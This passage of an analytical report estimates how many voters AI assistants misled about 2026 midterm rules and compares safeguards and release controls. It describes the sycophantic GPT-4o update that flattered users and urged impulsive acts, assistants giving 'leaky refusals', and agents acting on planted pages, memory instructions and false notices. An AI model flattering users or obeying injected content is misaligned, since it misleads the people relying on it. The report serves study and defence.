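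| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Uptake, for which there is so far only a judgement guided by a quiz |
| 4 | Abstain | The chance that a subtle fault goes unnoticed for weeks |

An analyst abstains when the experts cannot agree, or when their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Mengesha and colleagues treat abstention as a finding because it identifies a gap in the data. The weakest input sets the confidence of the whole result, so the midterm estimate can be no better than Tier 3 until someone measures uptake.

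Databases of reported AI incidents can supply a lower bound on the true number of cases, but it is usually far too low to help. For a case to reach a database, a voter given a wrong deadline would have to notice the mistake, trace it to the assistant, keep a record and tell someone who reports it. News coverage also favours dramatic events over small, private ones. The lower bound for misled voters is therefore close to zero, but that isn't evidence that few exist.

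### Uncertainty factors and random sampling

An uncertainty factor describes how far an estimate could be off in either direction. If the central figure is X and the factor is f, the analyst is 95% sure that the truth lies between X/f and X × f. A factor of 2 around 10 million therefore means 5 million to 20 million. Mengesha and colleagues use factors because these quantities cannot be negative and may be wrong by multiples rather than by a few per cent. They assume a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. A computer can then draw a random value with

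**value = X × exp(σZ), where σ = ln(f)/1.96**

and Z is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The method doesn't say what f should be, so the analyst has to choose it from the quality of the evidence.

For the midterms, the number of eligible people who asked an assistant how to vote or saw its answer is between about 8 million and 40 million. A central value of 18 million, divided or multiplied by a factor of 2.2, covers that range. The other inputs can have central values of 5% for the error rate (factor 3), two questions per person (factor 2) and 50% uptake (factor 1.7). These only roughly match the ranges from the surveys, audits and experiments, because a factor must extend the range by the same ratio above and below the central value.

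One random draw might give 26.9 million people, an error rate of 3.8%, two questions and an uptake of 57%. The chance of at least one misleading answer is then 7.4%, and about 1.1 million people are misled. A computer repeats this thousands of times and sorts the results. Here, an analyst can also get close by hand, because multiplying log-normal quantities gives another log-normal quantity, whose factor F follows from the separate factors:

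**ln F = √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)² + (ln f₄)²]**

With factors of 2.2, 3, 2 and 1.7, F is about 5. The central estimate is 18 million × 9.75% × 50%, or about 880,000 misled users before adjusting for any baseline. The 95% range is roughly 0.2 million to 4 million. The top of the range is a little under five times the central estimate because the chance of a misleading answer rises more slowly at high error rates. The average of the draws is about 1.2 million, higher than the central estimate, because a few draws are very large.

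Combining the low ends of all four inputs would give 40,000 people, and combining the high ends would give 16 million. Sampling gives a much narrower range, 200,000 to 4 million, because four unrelated inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction. But the inputs may not be entirely unrelated. The higher exposure figures include many readers of search summaries, who probably check less, so exposure and uptake could be high together, which would make the true range wider.

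| Input | Central value | Factor | 95% range | Misled users if only this input varies | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 18 million | 2.2 | 8 to 40 million | 0.4 to 1.9 million | 24% |
| Error rate | 5% | 3 | 1.7% to 15% | 0.3 to 2.5 million | 47% |
| Questions each | 2 | 2 | 1 to 4 | 0.5 to 1.7 million | 19% |
| Uptake | 50% | 1.7 | 29% to 85% | 0.5 to 1.5 million | 11% |

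The error rate contributes most to the estimate's uncertainty. An audit good enough to cut its uncertainty factor from 3 to 1.5 would reduce the overall factor from 5 to about 3.5. Cutting the factor for uptake from 1.7 to 1.2 would reduce the overall factor only to 4.6. Uptake contributes least, even though nobody has measured it for voting rules, partly because it can't exceed 100%. But this ranking depends on rejecting the sceptic's figure of 10%. If an analyst thinks uptake could be anywhere from 10% to 75%, it contributes nearly as much uncertainty as the error rate.

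### Trends and the self-harm case

The same sampling can estimate whether a problem is getting worse. Mengesha and colleagues compare two periods and sort the change into one of four classes, according to whether exposure rose or fell and whether harm per exposure rose or fell.

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
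| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

A fifth class, "Unclassifiable", covers trends that are flat or too uncertain to assign a direction. The classes describe direction only, so a "Mitigating" problem can still be large and growing in absolute terms.

The researchers' example is US conversations with AI assistants about suicide and self-harm. No company publishes how many of these go badly, so the researchers estimated the number from other figures. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to their estimate of weekly US users of all assistants. They then used OpenAI's tests to estimate the share of bad responses at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

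Between 2024 and 2025, harm grew by a factor of 1.7 (from 2.4 million to 4 million conversations) and exposure by a factor of 3 (from 4 million to 12 million), so harm per exposure fell to 1.7/3, or about 0.56 of its earlier value. The paper prints this fraction inverted, as 3/1.7. If the estimates are right, the class is Mitigating.

The researchers gave the harm figures an uncertainty factor of 2 and the exposure figures a factor of 1.5. With those inputs, harm per exposure falls in about 82% of random draws, rises in about 14%, and changes too little to count in the rest. The researchers treat only the difference between the falling and rising shares, about 69%, as evidence of a direction, and divide it between the two directions in proportion to those shares. The published weights are 58.6% for Mitigating, 9.8% for Escalating and 31.6% for Unclassifiable.

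Better data can make a similar trend much more certain. For self-driving vehicle crashes, the researchers had reports that US regulators require, and used a factor of only 1.1 for harm. Crashes per mile fell to 0.58 times their earlier value, almost the same drop as in the self-harm case, but Mitigating got a weight of 91%.

The self-harm weights are probably too cautious. The researchers drew harm and exposure independently, but they had calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses. An error in the number of users would change both figures by the same factor, so only errors in the share of bad responses affect the trend in harm per exposure. If that share is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in each year, Mitigating would get a weight of about 94%. This assumes that OpenAI's tests represent real conversations on every company's product, which is a much bigger assumption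 than any in the sampling.

The midterm question has no trend yet, because the audits before the 2024 election used different questions and graders.

### Checking an input against another source

The self-harm estimate relies on about 243 million Americans using assistants every week by December 2025, which is equal to 91% of the US adult population. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two months later only 49% of adults said they "ever" use chatbots. That is about 131 million people, and the number of weekly users must be smaller still. Users under 18 cannot explain the gap of 112 million, since there are only 73 million Americans of that age.

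The researchers' figure of 243 million seems to count some people twice. They started with ChatGPT's 850 million weekly users worldwide and counted about 18% of them as American, which gives 153 million. They then scaled this up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI products, which treats everyone who visited a rival as an additional person. But Pew Research Center found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT and 49% use any chatbot, so at most 5% use only a rival. Scaling up should therefore add about 11%, rather than the 59% the traffic method added.

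The estimate of 153 million is also too high, because 44% of adults is about 117 million people. Some of the difference could be teenagers or second accounts, and the 18% may be an overestimate.

If the true number of weekly users was close to 131 million, correcting this error would nearly halve the counts, and the 4 million harmful conversations in 2025 would be closer to 2 million. An uncertainty factor of 1.5 doesn't cover an error this large, because it extends the range down only to 162 million users. The fall in harm per exposure would not change, because the user count cancels out. An analyst should therefore compare every large input with an independent source before choosing an uncertainty factor. Comparing the user count with the population takes a minute and reveals a problem that no amount of random sampling would have.

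### Adding a fault that reaches many people at once

The range of 0.2 million to 4 million reflects ignorance about the inputs and makes almost no allowance for a common-cause failure, which needs its own calculation:

**misled users = people exposed × share using the product × share who ask while the fault lasts × share whose question it affects × uptake**

Suppose an operator's change makes an assistant treat the 2024 voting rules as current. The product reaches 60% of the 18 million people, half of the people who ask during the fault get a wrong rule, and half of them believe it. The table covers three durations of the fault. The chances are invented because nobody has published the data needed to estimate them.

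| Scenario | Share who ask while it lasts | Chance | Misled users if it happens | Average, allowing for the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady errors | 100% | Certain | 880,000 | 880,000 |
| Fault lasts one busy day | 5% | 5% | 135,000 | 7,000 |
| Fault lasts the final week | 30% | 2% | 810,000 | 16,000 |
| Fault lasts the whole period | 100% | 0.5% | 2.7 million | 14,000 |

On average, the three faults together add about 4% to the steady errors. But a fault in the final week would nearly double the number of misled users, and one that lasted from September to Election Day would mislead three times as many people as the steady errors do. A fault would also concentrate harm by giving large numbers of voters in the same state the same wrong rule, whereas the steady errors are many different mistakes scattered across the country.

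The conclusion about averages doesn't depend much on the invented probabilities. Even if a week-long fault were certain, it would mislead slightly fewer people than the steady errors. A fault lasting the whole period would need a 33% chance of occurring to mislead as many people on average as the steady errors do. An analyst who cares about the total should therefore concentrate on the everyday error rate, but how long a fault could go unnoticed matters more for avoiding a disaster.

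The steady figure may already include long-lasting shared errors. For example, five of the six models ISD tested gave Arizona's old deadline for fixing a signature, and the audit counted those answers. The last row should therefore cover only faults that begin after the audits or that auditors would miss.

### Subtracting the baseline

Some people would have got the rules wrong without an assistant, and others now have them right because they asked one. The analyst can get two different results, depending on which of these people they count. Suppose a share b of the 18 million would have held a false belief anyway, and everyone the assistant does not mislead ends up with the right answer.

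| Wrong without an assistant (b) | Newly misled | Corrected | Net change in people who are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 860,000 | 340,000 | +520,000 |
| 5% | 830,000 | 860,000 | −20,000 |
| 10% | 790,000 | 1.7 million | −920,000 |

The number of newly misled people barely changes, but the net effect switches from harmful to helpful when b reaches about 4.9%. For two facts about election rules, b could easily be higher than that, so assistants could have left voters better informed overall while misleading hundreds of thousands of them. Assuming that everyone else ends up right overstates the benefit of assistants, since some people ignore a correct answer. An analyst should report both the number of newly misled people and the net effect, because someone else's correct answer doesn't help a voter who misses a deadline.

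Nobody has measured b for the midterm rules, but two trials compare assistants with other sources. One of them, *BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher), randomly gave 1,463 Californians either the official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures or a chatbot that drew its answers from that guide. The chatbot group did 18% better on detailed questions, answered them in 10% less time, and were about half as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer. The chatbot made no difference to accuracy on basic questions, which the opening of the guide answers. A week later, without access to either source, the two groups scored the same.

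The basic questions are closer to asking for a registration deadline, which suggests that an assistant adds little for voters who would otherwise read an official source. But many voters would not read one, given that 89% of the same sample had received the printed guide and only 54% of those usually or always read it. BallotBot is also a best case, because its makers restricted it to one accurate document, whereas an ordinary assistant searches the whole web.

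Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and their collaborators ran the other trial, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). They asked 1,147 people in the UK to research two of four issues (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about all four issues before and after the research. Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by similar amounts, and the chatbot group finished 6% to 10% faster.

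If that result carried over to voting rules, replacing search with an assistant would have a net effect near zero. It may not, because a search for a state's deadline usually leads to an official page with the right date, so search is harder for an assistant to match on voting rules than on immigration policy.

### Whether the fears are overblown

The UK AI Security Institute's own summary of this research, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, concludes that widespread concerns about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". It reports that 13% of eligible UK voters had used chatbots to look up political issues around the 2024 general election, and that people who did so in the trials became better informed. In a further trial with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic made no detectable difference to participants' knowledge. The small share of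 US adults who used chatbots for the midterms also suggests that the concerns may be exaggerated.

The trials do not quite show that chatbots and search are equivalent. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance that a difference between −0.05 and 0.05 would be negligible. They estimated the difference at 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. They treat the result as support for equivalence because this interval contains the whole negligible range, but to establish equivalence the interval would have to fit inside that range. Researching an issue had an effect of 0.26 on the same scale, so the data are consistent with chatbots being anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective.

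The trials also could not have detected a rare fault. They used a few models in short sessions, on subjects that thousands of reliable pages cover. A wrong rule that reached millions of users for a week would not show up in a trial held in any other week. The finding on persuasive prompts seems to conflict with the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which persuasive models shifted opinions by more than nine points. The tasks may explain the difference, since participants in the trials were researching factual claims, while those in the 2025 experiments were discussing a single opinion with a model that argued for one side.

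In the institute's survey, 87% of those who had used chatbots for political information found them accurate, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because people who believe a false answer will also rate it as accurate.

The sceptics are probably right that assistants have not made the average voter less informed. But with 18 million people exposed, assistants could benefit voters overall and still newly mislead 800,000 of them. Safeguards could reduce that number without losing the overall benefit.

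### What expert judgement can add

Experts can estimate figures that no survey or audit provides, such as the chance of a shared fault. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent attempt to do this for AI risks, consulted 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. The experts gave anonymous ratings with reasons, saw each other's, and could revise their own over three rounds.

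One of the 24 risks, close to the subject of this report, was false or misleading information that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently. The experts rated its severity at 3.44 out of 5, the fifth highest. They gave it a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody adds AI-specific safeguards, with a 95% interval from 8.9% to 18.1%. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democratic norms. They estimated that cost-effective measures by governments and companies would lower the chance to between 5% and 10%.

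None of these figures can go into the midterm formula, because they concern a far more extreme outcome over five years and different experts may have imagined different routes to it. Saeri and colleagues state that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The interval describes uncertainty in the panel's average, so adding experts would narrow it even if they all shared the same mistaken assumption. The study is more useful for deciding which risks deserve a detailed threat model, and its high rating for false information supports building one for that risk.

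The method would be more useful for the midterms with a narrower question. An analyst could ask people who have run large online services how likely it is that, between 1 September and 3 November, a change to a leading assistant makes it give most of its users a wrong voting rule for more than a day. Answers from 0.5% to 5% would be good enough to replace the invented probabilities in the fault table. If the answers ran from 0.01% to 10%, the highest would be more than 100 times the lowest, and the analyst should not give a probability but could still report how many people such a fault would mislead.

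## Choosing safeguards for the answer and the interface

In the central estimate for the midterms, AI assistants misled about 880,000 people on how to vote. A safeguard can lower that number by reducing the error rate, the number of people who rely on the model's own answer, or the share who believe a wrong one. Halving any of these roughly halves the total, so the choice of safeguard depends on how large a reduction each can achieve and how many good answers users lose as a result.

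### Grounding answers in vetted sources

Grounding means tying an answer to retrieved sources that support it. Ordinary web search is a weak form of grounding because it can return an old page or a planted one. In the June audit by De la Fuente and colleagues, 12% of the English answers to ordinary questions were outdated or inaccurate even with web search turned on. A stricter approach limits the model to pre-approved sources.

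The University of Maryland's *VIOLETS* describes a chatbot of this kind, built for voters in Montgomery County, Maryland. The researchers collected pages from the state and county election boards, kept only material relevant to the 2026 midterms, and cut it into short passages. When a voter asks a question, the software finds the seven passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, which writes the answer. The software then deletes any link that is not on an approved list. If the passages don't contain enough to answer the question, the software sends it to a person.

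The chatbot can still give a wrong answer if an official page is out of date, the passage with the right deadline ranks too low to reach the model, or the model misreads the passages it receives. The link filter removes invented addresses, but it can't check whether an approved page supports the sentence next to it. The main drawback is that the chatbot can't answer questions about other states. A national version would need current pages from 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions.

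The researchers planned to ask their chatbot and GPT-4o-mini on its own the same questions, which would isolate the effect of grounding. A judge model would score each substantive answer for accuracy from 0 to 100. A chatbot that referred every hard question to a person would do well on this test, so the researchers should also report how many questions it referred. They also planned a randomised trial with county residents around the November election, but the University of Maryland project page describes only the design.

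The closest evidence that restricting a chatbot to an official source helps comes from BallotBot, which was limited to California's official ballot guide. Its users did 18% better on detailed questions than people who got the guide itself. But the experiment compared a chatbot with a document, so it can't show how much worse the chatbot would have been without the guide.

### Testing how models weigh their sources

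When no vetted source covers a question, the model has to choose which web pages to rely on. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested how models do this, and a developer can run the same kind of test before release. They compared trials that differed only in the news site named as the source. The models changed their answers more for the more reliable site just 51% or 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

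Telling a model to rate the source first takes almost no effort, but it doesn't help much. The instruction raised the correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the model's change from about 0.03 to 0.09, where 1 would be perfect. The models' ratings were only moderately accurate, and the models didn't fully act on them.

A general warning can make a model more careful but also less useful. Kanaan and colleagues gave five models simulated tools and notices asking for actions such as a payment or a calendar change. Each false notice had a genuine counterpart. The table shows how often the models acted with and without a short forewarning.

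| Model | False notices, no warning | False notices, warning | Genuine notices, no warning | Genuine notices, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

If 5 in every 100 notices are false, the warning would prevent about one harmful action for both Gemini and Gemma 2 27B, but it would block about 39 legitimate actions for Gemini and about seven for Gemma. A developer therefore needs to measure both effects on a realistic mix of true and false material. The experiment tested actions rather than answers to users, and most of the models were small, so a developer can't use these figures directly in the formula.

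### Rewarding abstention

An assistant can avoid giving a false deadline by saying it doesn't know the date. Developers can encourage this by taking off points for wrong answers. In the SimpleQA comparison, the OpenAI model that abstained more gave about a third as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones. The models differed in other ways, so the scoring may not explain the whole gap.

Abstention would cost more on voting rules, because most answers about them are sound. If a model declines to give answers that each have a probability p of being sound, then for every misleading answer it avoids, it loses

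**p / (1 − p) sound answers**

A model that abstains at random withholds about 0.4 sound answers for every unsound one if 30% of its answers are sound, 4 if 80% are, and 19 if 95% are. Abstention therefore withholds few sound answers only when the model can pick out its weak ones.

It also does little about errors the model is confident in. For example, a model that has seen Arizona's old signature deadline on many pages may well be as confident in it as in a correct one.

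### Training against sycophancy

Assistants often let a user's mistake pass without comment. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 500 paragraphs that each contained one false statement and no request. A judge model scored whether the assistant corrected the falsehood. The average score was 39.6%, and models from xAI, the highest-scoring developer, averaged 50.6%. Most assistants neither mentioned the falsehood nor repeated it. A voter who mentions the wrong deadline in passing may easily take that silence for agreement.

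This test measures the problem rather than the effect of training against it. In the earlier example, leading questions raised the overall error rate from 5% to 6.5%, so training that removed the difference entirely would cut the rate by roughly a quarter. The benefit would probably be larger for rumours, which people more often raise because they already half believe them.

Too much training in this direction could make an assistant dispute things users have right, so auditors should include some questions that contain the correct date.

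Users can try to reduce sycophancy themselves. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), David Rand of Cornell University recommends giving the assistant a standing instruction to say what is true rather than what the user wants to hear. He reports that this changes the answers, but gives no measurements. The people who most need such an instruction are probably the least likely to write one. Rand also suggests comparing several models. This helps with isolated errors, but would often have failed with Arizona's deadline.

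### Sending voters to official sources

An operator can reduce how many people rely on the model's own answer by showing them an official one. Voting rules are a good place to start, because an official source exists for nearly every question. Official answers also seem more necessary for voting logistics than for questions about candidates, since AFP reports that the chatbots in Forum AI's study made more mistakes on logistics.

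In early 2026, ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 39.4% of its answers and Google's AI summaries did so in 55.6%, according to the States United Democracy Center. For questions about the nearest polling place, the rates were 88.2% for ChatGPT and 100% for Google, compared with 33.6% and 50% for other questions. States United explains that an assistant can't know a voter's address, so it has to refer the voter to the official lookup tool. Operators could have assistants make the same referral for deadlines and identification rules.

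OpenAI went further in its 2026 work with the voting information organisation Democracy Works. ChatGPT now shows registration rules, deadlines and voting locations that Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials, and links to official sites. The service works in multiple languages, which could help Spanish speakers, who get worse answers from every model ISD tested. The Associated Press supplies live vote counts once polls close, so ChatGPT doesn't have to rely as much on scattered reports about who is winning.

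OpenAI hasn't reported how many people saw this information or how often it prevented a mistake. It announced that the service was live on 20 October, a day after Michigan's deadline for registering online or by mail, so some voters may have asked too early to benefit. ChatGPT made errors on one in ten voting questions in October tests, but NPR doesn't say whether those tests came before or after the change.

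Claude displays a banner that directs people with election questions to TurboVote, a service also run by Democracy Works. States United favours this design because the banner sits outside the generated text and doesn't depend on the model getting anything right. However, a voter who reads a confidently worded answer may ignore the banner next to it.

Using the same supplier for both products could create a common-cause failure. If Democracy Works entered a wrong deadline, both ChatGPT and TurboVote could pass it on, and a voter who compared them would see the same wrong date in both. A shared database is probably still safer than relying on each model's memory, since one organisation can monitor and correct it, but operators should compare a sample of its entries with state websites.

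An operator can remove the generated answer altogether, as Google did in February when it switched to lists of links. States United reports that mentions of state election sites then fell to 0%, but this overstates the loss, because the lists in private browsing sessions still contained an average of 1.6 links to state government pages. But the average list had nearly ten links, and voters had to work out for themselves which one to trust.

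### Refusals that leak

A refusal protects nobody if the assistant then gives the answer. NPR asked chatbots whom to vote for, posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative. It got "leaky refusals", in which the chatbots usually gave a list once told that the voter was in a hurry and wanted a quick one. Every chatbot except Gemini gave lists to both the liberal and the conservative.

The initial refusal may make the later list look more carefully considered than it is. NPR's test was about recommendations, but the same could happen with voting rules if an assistant linked to the state's website and then added a deadline from memory. An auditor should therefore keep asking after the first refusal and count an answer as a referral only if the model adds no claims of its own.

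### Citations, warnings and checking tools

A link to a source lets users check an answer, but it can also make a wrong answer look reliable. Suppose 100 people see a wrong deadline, and 50 of them would believe it without a link. With a link, 8 people click and find the right date. If the link doesn't affect the other 92, 46 people believe the wrong date. But if it raises their rate of belief from 50% to 55%, about 51 people do, slightly more than without the link.

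The example assumes that the linked page has the right date. But the analysis cited by States United found that the sources in Google's AI Overviews often didn't support the answers, and people who click on such a link may assume they missed the relevant passage. A page, such as a list of deadlines from 2024, can also support the claim but be wrong itself.

Operators could check each claim against the cited passage before showing the answer. They could also display the relevant sentence and the page's date beside each citation link, so that a voter could spot an outdated 2024 deadline without opening the page.

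Stated uncertainty helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. A permanent notice that "AI can make mistakes" appears equally on both, and people may soon stop noticing it. In the Penn State experiment with false health claims, a warning icon alone did not reduce trust, though clicking a verification button did. A more useful warning would tell the voter that the assistant found only a 2024 page and couldn't confirm this year's deadline.

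Checking tools could plausibly cut uptake by a fifth if enough people used them. Suppose 62.5% of people would believe a wrong date without checking, 25% check, and 80% of checks succeed. Uptake is then 0.625 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.8), or 50%. Cutting that by a fifth, to 40%, would require 45% of people to check. Nearly half of the Penn State participants checked when they had the option, but voters in a hurry would probably check less than people in a study.

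### Warning people before they meet a rumour

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim, and explaining what is wrong with it, before they encounter it. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,432 registered US voters just before the 2024 presidential election.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two topics, illegal voting by non-citizens or inaccurate voter rolls. About nine in ten participants talked to a scripted chatbot built on GPT-4o, and the rest read an article that GPT-4o had written. The treatment group got arguments against two rumours on their topic, while the control group got material on other subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two real articles promoting the rumours and rated their agreement with them from 0 to 10.

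| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 10 | Difference straight afterwards | Difference at recontact, 11–15 November |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the rumours covered | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Agreement with rumours on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08, not statistically significant |

Agreement with the rumours averaged about 4.7 at the start, so the effect was a reduction of about 7% immediately and about 4% at recontact. Both are far less than a fifth. The 95% interval for the later effect runs from 0.05 to 0.35 points, so that effect could be very small.

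The result looks better if the aim is to prevent new false beliefs. After participants read the articles, average agreement with the rumours rose by 0.19 points in the control group and fell by 0.13 in the treatment group. Prebunking therefore more than cancelled the articles' average effect. The percentages are smaller because many people already agreed with the rumours, and one short warning did little to change that.

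Linegar and colleagues report that articles worked about as well as the chatbot, which matters because an election office can publish an article cheaply. But the article group had only 624 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The effect on the other topic suggests that prebunking may offer some protection against rumours it doesn't mention.

Prebunking doesn't suit the midterm question well, because the experiment concerned familiar rumours in articles rather than an assistant's own mistakes. Nobody can list every wrong deadline an assistant might invent, and the obvious way to warn people is to publicise the correct deadline. Prebunking is more useful against claims that return at every election, such as claims that dead people are voting.

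### Three safeguards compared

The central estimate assumes that 18 million people ask two questions each, 5% of answers mislead, and half of the people who get a misleading answer believe it. That makes 36 million answers, of which 1.8 million mislead and 34.2 million are sound. The comparison below also assumes that the official source is always right and that each safeguard works equally well on every question. The sizes of the three changes are illustrative.

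| Safeguard | Misled users | Reduction | Useful answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 880,000 | | |
| Halve the error rate | 440,000 | 49% | None if the answers improve; 1.7 million if the model abstains on half of the misleading answers and 5% of the sound ones |
| Send 80% of questions to an official source | 180,000 | 80% | Close to none if a panel shows the official answer; 13.7 million if voters get only a link and half of them follow it |
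| Cut uptake by a fifth | 700,000 | 20% | 0.4 million with targeted warnings; 3.4 million with general ones |

In the last row, the useful answers lost are sound answers that people would otherwise have believed. A general warning that makes people a fifth less likely to believe any answer would lose 3.4 million of them (34.2 million × 50% × 20%). A targeted warning might appear on 40% of misleading answers and 5% of sound ones, and halve belief wherever it appears. It would also cut uptake of misleading answers by a fifth, but would lose only about 0.4 million sound ones.

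All three safeguards together would leave about 72,000 misled users, a reduction of 92%. The percentages are more reliable than the counts, because an error in the number of people exposed would change every count by the same factor.

Official sources rank first partly because 80% is a larger cut than a half or a fifth. But an 80% cut is also realistic, since ChatGPT already referred voters to state sites in 88% of answers about polling places. Halving the error rate looks achievable for the weaker products, since Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information about three times as often as ChatGPT in October. Cutting uptake by a fifth is probably the hardest, because millions of users would have to change their behaviour.

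Referring users to official sources would help less if operators referred only the easy questions. If the 20% of questions that the model still answered accounted for half of all misleading answers, about 440,000 people would be misled, no better than halving the error rate. If instead a quarter of the referrals also included the model's own answer, the number of misled users would double from about 180,000 to about 360,000.

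For voting rules, the best choice is therefore a panel that shows the official answer inside the assistant. It protects people who wouldn't click a link, and it removes few useful answers. Grounding answers in sources and abstaining matter more for questions about candidates, where no official answer exists.

### Objections to these safeguards

Refusing to answer may push people towards worse sources. Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on where they go. Suppose an assistant gives only a link for 80% of questions, half of those voters follow it, and the other half look elsewhere. If the other sources mislead as often as the assistant did, about 530,000 people are misled, still a reduction of 40%. If they mislead twice as often, the benefit disappears:

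**0.2 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% = 5%**

The objection therefore applies strongly to bare refusals but only weakly to panels that supply the answer. It is also stronger for rumours than for deadlines. When reporters tested false stories from foreign propaganda, the first page of search links left more of the stories unchallenged than chatbots did, so a chatbot that refused to discuss such stories could easily leave users worse informed.

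Vetted lists also give companies power over what counts as true, which is a reasonable worry because even a careful list involves choices people can dispute. In its study, States United placed its own election facts pages among the trustworthy nonprofits and put YouTube in a "Mixed and Unreliable" category, even though state election officials post videos there. Official sources make mistakes too. For example, an FBI office announced that Election Day was Wednesday.

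Doing without a list of approved sources isn't neutral either, because campaigns now write pages for chatbots to repeat. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR that a chatbot's answer about a candidate may simply reflect who worked hardest to get into it. A sensible compromise would be to use strict lists only where the law makes an office responsible for the answer, as it does for registration deadlines. Operators should publish those lists so that outsiders can challenge them. For disputed claims about candidates, showing several named sources would give the operator less control over the answer.

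Companies may resist safeguards because users prefer agreeable models. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic replies as better and were more inclined to reuse the models that gave them. Sturgeon and colleagues also accept that some users may prefer assistants that score lower on their tests. An operator that made its assistant disagree more often could lose users to a rival.

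Yet people say they want accuracy. Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 US chatbot users, most of whom said they would trust and use a model less if it gave reliable sources no extra weight. These findings are compatible because users can see when an assistant agrees with them but usually can't see when it is wrong. The Brennan Center found that chatbots could sympathise with users and still reject their conspiracy theories, so the commercial cost of contradicting users may also be smaller than it appears. The conflict rarely arises for voting rules, since few people want a particular answer to questions such as when registration closes.

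### Matching safeguards to failure paths

The ratings below are judgements about how much each safeguard would help with questions about voting rules. "Checking tools" includes links and targeted warnings.

Most safeguards do little against a bad change by the operator, because the same change could switch them off. An official panel that runs separately from the model is a partial exception. But an owner who wants to push a view controls everything in the product, including the panel, so only checks that lead users outside the product are likely to help.

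| Failure path | Vetted sources | Abstention | Official panel | Less sycophancy | Checking tools | Prebunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Strong | Strong, if the model knows it is unsure | Strong | Little | Some | Little |
| Poor retrieval | Strong | Some | Strong | Little | Some | Little |
| Planted web pages | Strong | Some | Strong | Little | Some, but weak in a data void | Some, for predictable rumours |
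| Planted memory instructions | Some | Little | Strong | Little | Some | Little |
| Changes by the operator | Little | Little | Some, if it runs separately | Little | Some | Little |
| A model built to push a view | Little | Little | Little | Little | Some, outside the product | Some, from other sources |
| Sycophancy | Some | Some | Some | Strong | Some | Some |

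## Controlling releases, watching for failures and correcting them

An operator can send a change, along with any fault in it, to every user of an assistant within a day. The operator therefore needs ways to catch faults before they reach most users, and to get correct information to people who have already been misled. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is a useful case because the company published two accounts of what went wrong.

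### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

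None of the company's checks stopped the release.

| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None of them tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | It measured approval, which agreement can raise |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model felt "slightly off" | OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions |
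| Safety tests | Did not block the launch | They mostly covered malicious users, and tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress |

OpenAI later said that overruling the testers had been the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. It began restoring the old version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. Some users therefore had the faulty model for about five days.

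Afterwards, OpenAI promised to let problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, consider an opt-in trial phase, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. Earlier the same week, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. These are sensible changes, but both the promises and the account of the causes come from OpenAI, which called that account an early assessment.

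### Tests that can block a release

The GPT-4o case suggests that an operator should decide before testing which results will stop a release. Otherwise, people who want to launch can cite a good result to discount a bad one. Testers who object should also be able to delay the launch until someone answers their objections in writing.

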